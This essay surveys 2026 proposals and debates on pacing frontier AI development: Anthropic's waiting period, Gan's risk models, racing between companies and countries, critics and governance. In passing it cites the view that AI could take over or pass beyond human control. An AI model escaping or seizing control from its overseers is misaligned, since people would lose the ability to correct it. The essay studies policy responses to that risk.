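The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

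The wait gives evaluators a chance to find faults in a model before it shapes its successors, but even 90 days is short. The committee that studied leaded petrol in the 1920s took seven months and still could not say what longer exposure would do.

Amodei rejects a complete stop. He thinks that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that companies can build it safely.

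### Three ways to slow AI

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and he distinguishes three kinds. Input limits reduce the resources, mainly computing power, that companies put into improving AI. Safety gates require companies to meet a safety standard before they go further. Speed limits cap progress in a given period. He thinks lasting success would need all three in sequence.

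In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose an input limit. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would verify the figures, and companies would move most of the computing power used for capability research to customers and safety research. In one example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%. Leicht agrees that such limits are easy to measure but thinks companies could game them fairly easily. A company might describe capability research as safety research.

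Amodei's fifth principle would work as a safety gate, which needs a measurement that people can trust. Stock exchanges can stop trading after a 7% fall because everyone can see the price, but there is no obvious equivalent for the safety of an AI model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers requiring each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% per month. It calls a well-implemented version of this rule ideal, but notes that risk assessment is subjective.

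A waiting period avoids much of this difficulty because anyone can check whether it has passed, although someone still has to decide which models are new enough to trigger it. Leicht adds that people can support pacing without supporting strict safety standards, since slower progress would itself give society time to react.

### When delay reduces the danger

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models what a company could achieve with extra time. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Better AI models speed up capability research, so the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half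 about three.

The danger of catastrophe per month is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*Ḟ*] e^(−*S*)

where *F* is capability and *Ḟ* is the speed at which it rises. The first term, *h*, is the danger of having models of that capability in use, and the second is the danger of moving to stronger ones, so the model includes both yearly and per-step risk. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger from every later model.

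Most of the numbers are assumptions. Gan took several from the AI Futures Project's worked example and chose or fitted the others.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance if government caps each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
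| Time a rival needs to catch a halted leader | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Doubling time of computing power | 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Share for capability research, safety research and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% | Gan's assumption |
| Later danger removed by a month of safety research | 8.3% | Fitted to the 40% figure |

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The 75% is also far above many other estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%.

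The model is more useful for showing what the benefit of delay depends on. An extra month of pause reduces the total danger by roughly

*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of running the current model for that month. At the start of the takeoff this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so learning is worth far more than the added exposure. After about month 16 the result is negative. By then the current model is already dangerous, and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to protect.

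In Gan's model, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This isn't evidence that pauses work, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce that result. If the company also moved its computing power from capability research to safety research during the pause, the chance would fall to 15%.

If safety research produces no new knowledge, delay only postpones the danger from each step and prolongs the danger from existing models. Under that assumption, a limit on capability research that delays the end of the takeoff by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's example.

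A complete pause at the start is an exception. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during the pause. The result assumes that doubling the speed of a step only doubles its danger per month. If haste makes each step more dangerous, the faster progress after a pause could cancel the benefit.

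Gan also tests a rule resembling Amodei's waiting period, in which researchers may use only older models. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the rule's effect on the chance of catastrophe ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers lowers the chance in every set, by 15 to 71 points. Because the tested lag is 21 months, these figures do not apply to a 14-day wait, but they suggest that a wait helps more reliably if companies also use it for safety research.

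A government might promise both to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. In Gan's example, the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. The 18-month takeoff and the year of delay give the government 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the government cannot keep both promises under any policy.

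When it is at least 69% as productive, the company can keep both by spending a year entirely on safety and then repeating the normal path of development with more computing power. At 69%, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

### Companies and countries that race

In two companion papers, Gan examines who would accept a slowdown. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize. Each gains from finishing early but considers only part of the danger its speed creates for everyone. They finish the takeoff in 18 months. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint benefit would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 18-month figure is again an input, because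 Gan sets the strength of competition to produce it.

If only one company follows the slower rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

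*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. The follower starts six months behind, and more than 80% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, that help fades as the follower closes the gap, so catching up takes twelve months. But computing power keeps growing during an agreed pause, so after two years a country that secretly broke the agreement could catch up in less than six months. The other country then needs more expensive monitoring to detect a breach in time.

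In the example, an agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed national interests and costs. The paper also finds that limiting monthly risk in the leading country can lower that country's own risk but raise the world's, because the follower catches up when AI is already very capable.

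### Critics who want a longer slowdown

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees with Amodei about the danger but thinks his remedy is much too weak. He imagines a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver should stop. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

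He calculates that if AI passes beyond human control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would gain at most 84 days. The gain would be smaller if Anthropic made progress during the waits, which it could do by working with its older models. Researchers at the AI Futures Project have estimated the delays in more detail.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
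| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all office work |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

Lifland gives the first three estimates and stresses that the ones for the longer wait are very uncertain. Larsen and Dean give the last, and think even a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over. By these estimates, the measures Anthropic has adopted would provide very little of the year or two that Amodei wants.

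Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is far shorter, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, which neither can measure.

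Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without assurance that competitors will do the same. Häggström considers this indefensible, arguing that people who might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Gan's model suggests that a company acting alone would reduce the danger only modestly. But the model leaves out the effect on public opinion, and some people want companies to stop unilaterally because that would alarm voters and governments.

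### Objections to slowing down

Any delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei takes this seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. This is the exposure argument applied to medicine, and it is much stronger against a slowdown of many years than against a two-week wait.

In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace lists reasons why fast progress might be safer. For example, speeding up now might make later progress slower, or safety research might be most useful just before dangerous AI arrives. Gan's model partly supports the second possibility. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of earlier knowledge becomes useless, the best pause begins after about nine months, but still before the last three months, when most of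 the danger arises.

Others doubt the forecast. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accepts that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but finds it less clear how much such automation would speed up AI or create severe risks. It recommends preparing for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* remarks that the "fast" progress opponents of pacing want to protect is very fast by historical standards but much slower than supporters expect. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how fast AI will progress, and the two sides might respond similarly to the same speed.

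President Trump objects that slowing AI would let China catch up. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he ruled out slowing down, blamed "very negative forces" for growing opposition to AI, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Unlike most critics of the companies, he rejects both the alarm about fast AI and the proposal to slow it. His government has still taken some precautions, including the accord with AI companies and a September agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Both measures could shorten response time without slowing AI.

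The objection about rivals is stronger against a long unilateral slowdown than a short one. If a leader that halts really has a year before its rival catches up, it can pause for a few months and stay ahead. If the lead is smaller, or the rival depends less on the leader's ideas, the leader has less time to pause. John Strand, a security expert interviewed by TechRadar, compares the situation to the nuclear arms race and doubts that restrictions can hold unless China, the United States and the main companies negotiate together.

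Some supporters of rapid progress favour pacing because they think a controlled pace now allows more progress in the long run. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht gives a political reason for this view. If AI advances so quickly that politicians panic, they may shut down a laboratory, ban new models or bring the industry under national security control. A moderate limit could prevent a much harsher one. The argument accepts that speed can be dangerous, though the danger it stresses is a hasty government response. It will persuade only those who expect such a crackdown, and a limit might instead make further restrictions easier to pass.

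### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, agrees that the present race could lead to the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the competing companies write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. He argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, also allows that the call for pacing may be sincere but points out that extra time would be strategically useful to the leading companies.

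Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that evaluators will depend on the people they are checking if AI companies pay them the same as staff, and will eventually apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth as much. Karpf expects them to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

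There is some evidence for this worry. Amodei wrote of Anthropic's risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. METR's later assessment only partly solved the problem, because of Anthropic's redactions. Investors also did not seem to regard the 14-day wait as a serious cost. Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8% in early trading after the news, though shares can rise for many reasons.

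Amodei's November principles address part of the criticism, because they would require testing and evaluators and let the government overrule a company. He also wrote that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. But until legislators act, Anthropic decides how long it waits and can change that decision.

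Mowshowitz also criticises Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good safety practices spread to competitors that want to attract the same staff and customers. He replies that a leading company also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that it gives Anthropic more influence over safety.

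China's government objects to who would benefit from the American proposals. TechRadar reports that Beijing called them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook" after Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The word "fearmongering" suggests doubt about the danger, but the statement does not defend rapid progress or reject international rules. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls that slow its AI industry. China has reason to ask whether an agreement would preserve an American advantage, as the Soviet Union did when it considered the Baruch Plan.

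Landemore and Tang think neither the companies nor the two governments can solve this alone. They describe a race between companies inside a race between countries, in which American companies and officials use the Chinese threat as their main argument against binding rules. They compare both races to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter would prefer a share of the stag and chases a hare only after losing faith in the others.

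Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 2 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. A company should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all its rivals will. If it has two rivals and thinks each has an independent 70% chance of slowing down, the chance that both will is only 49%, so it races, though slightly more trust would change its decision.

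Gan's companies face a different problem. Even when one slows down, the others can still gain from pushing ahead because they value winning so highly. In that case, more trust would not be enough, and the companies would need a rule that binds everyone. Which description fits real companies better depends on how much they value winning compared with avoiding a shared disaster. Amodei's refusal to adopt a 60-day wait unilaterally is consistent with both. In either case, companies need a way to check whether their rivals keep their promises.

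Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who are engaged by AI companies and apply those companies' own standards cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of companies and governments. They accept that AI is moving dangerously fast, but dispute the right of a few executives or two governments to choose its speed.

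The Cambridge review board of 1976 is a modest precedent for a global assembly, since ordinary residents came to understand a technical dispute over gene splicing and reached a workable decision. But the city council could turn the board's recommendations into law. No equivalent body could enact a global assembly's decisions, so they would take effect only if the American and Chinese governments chose to follow them.
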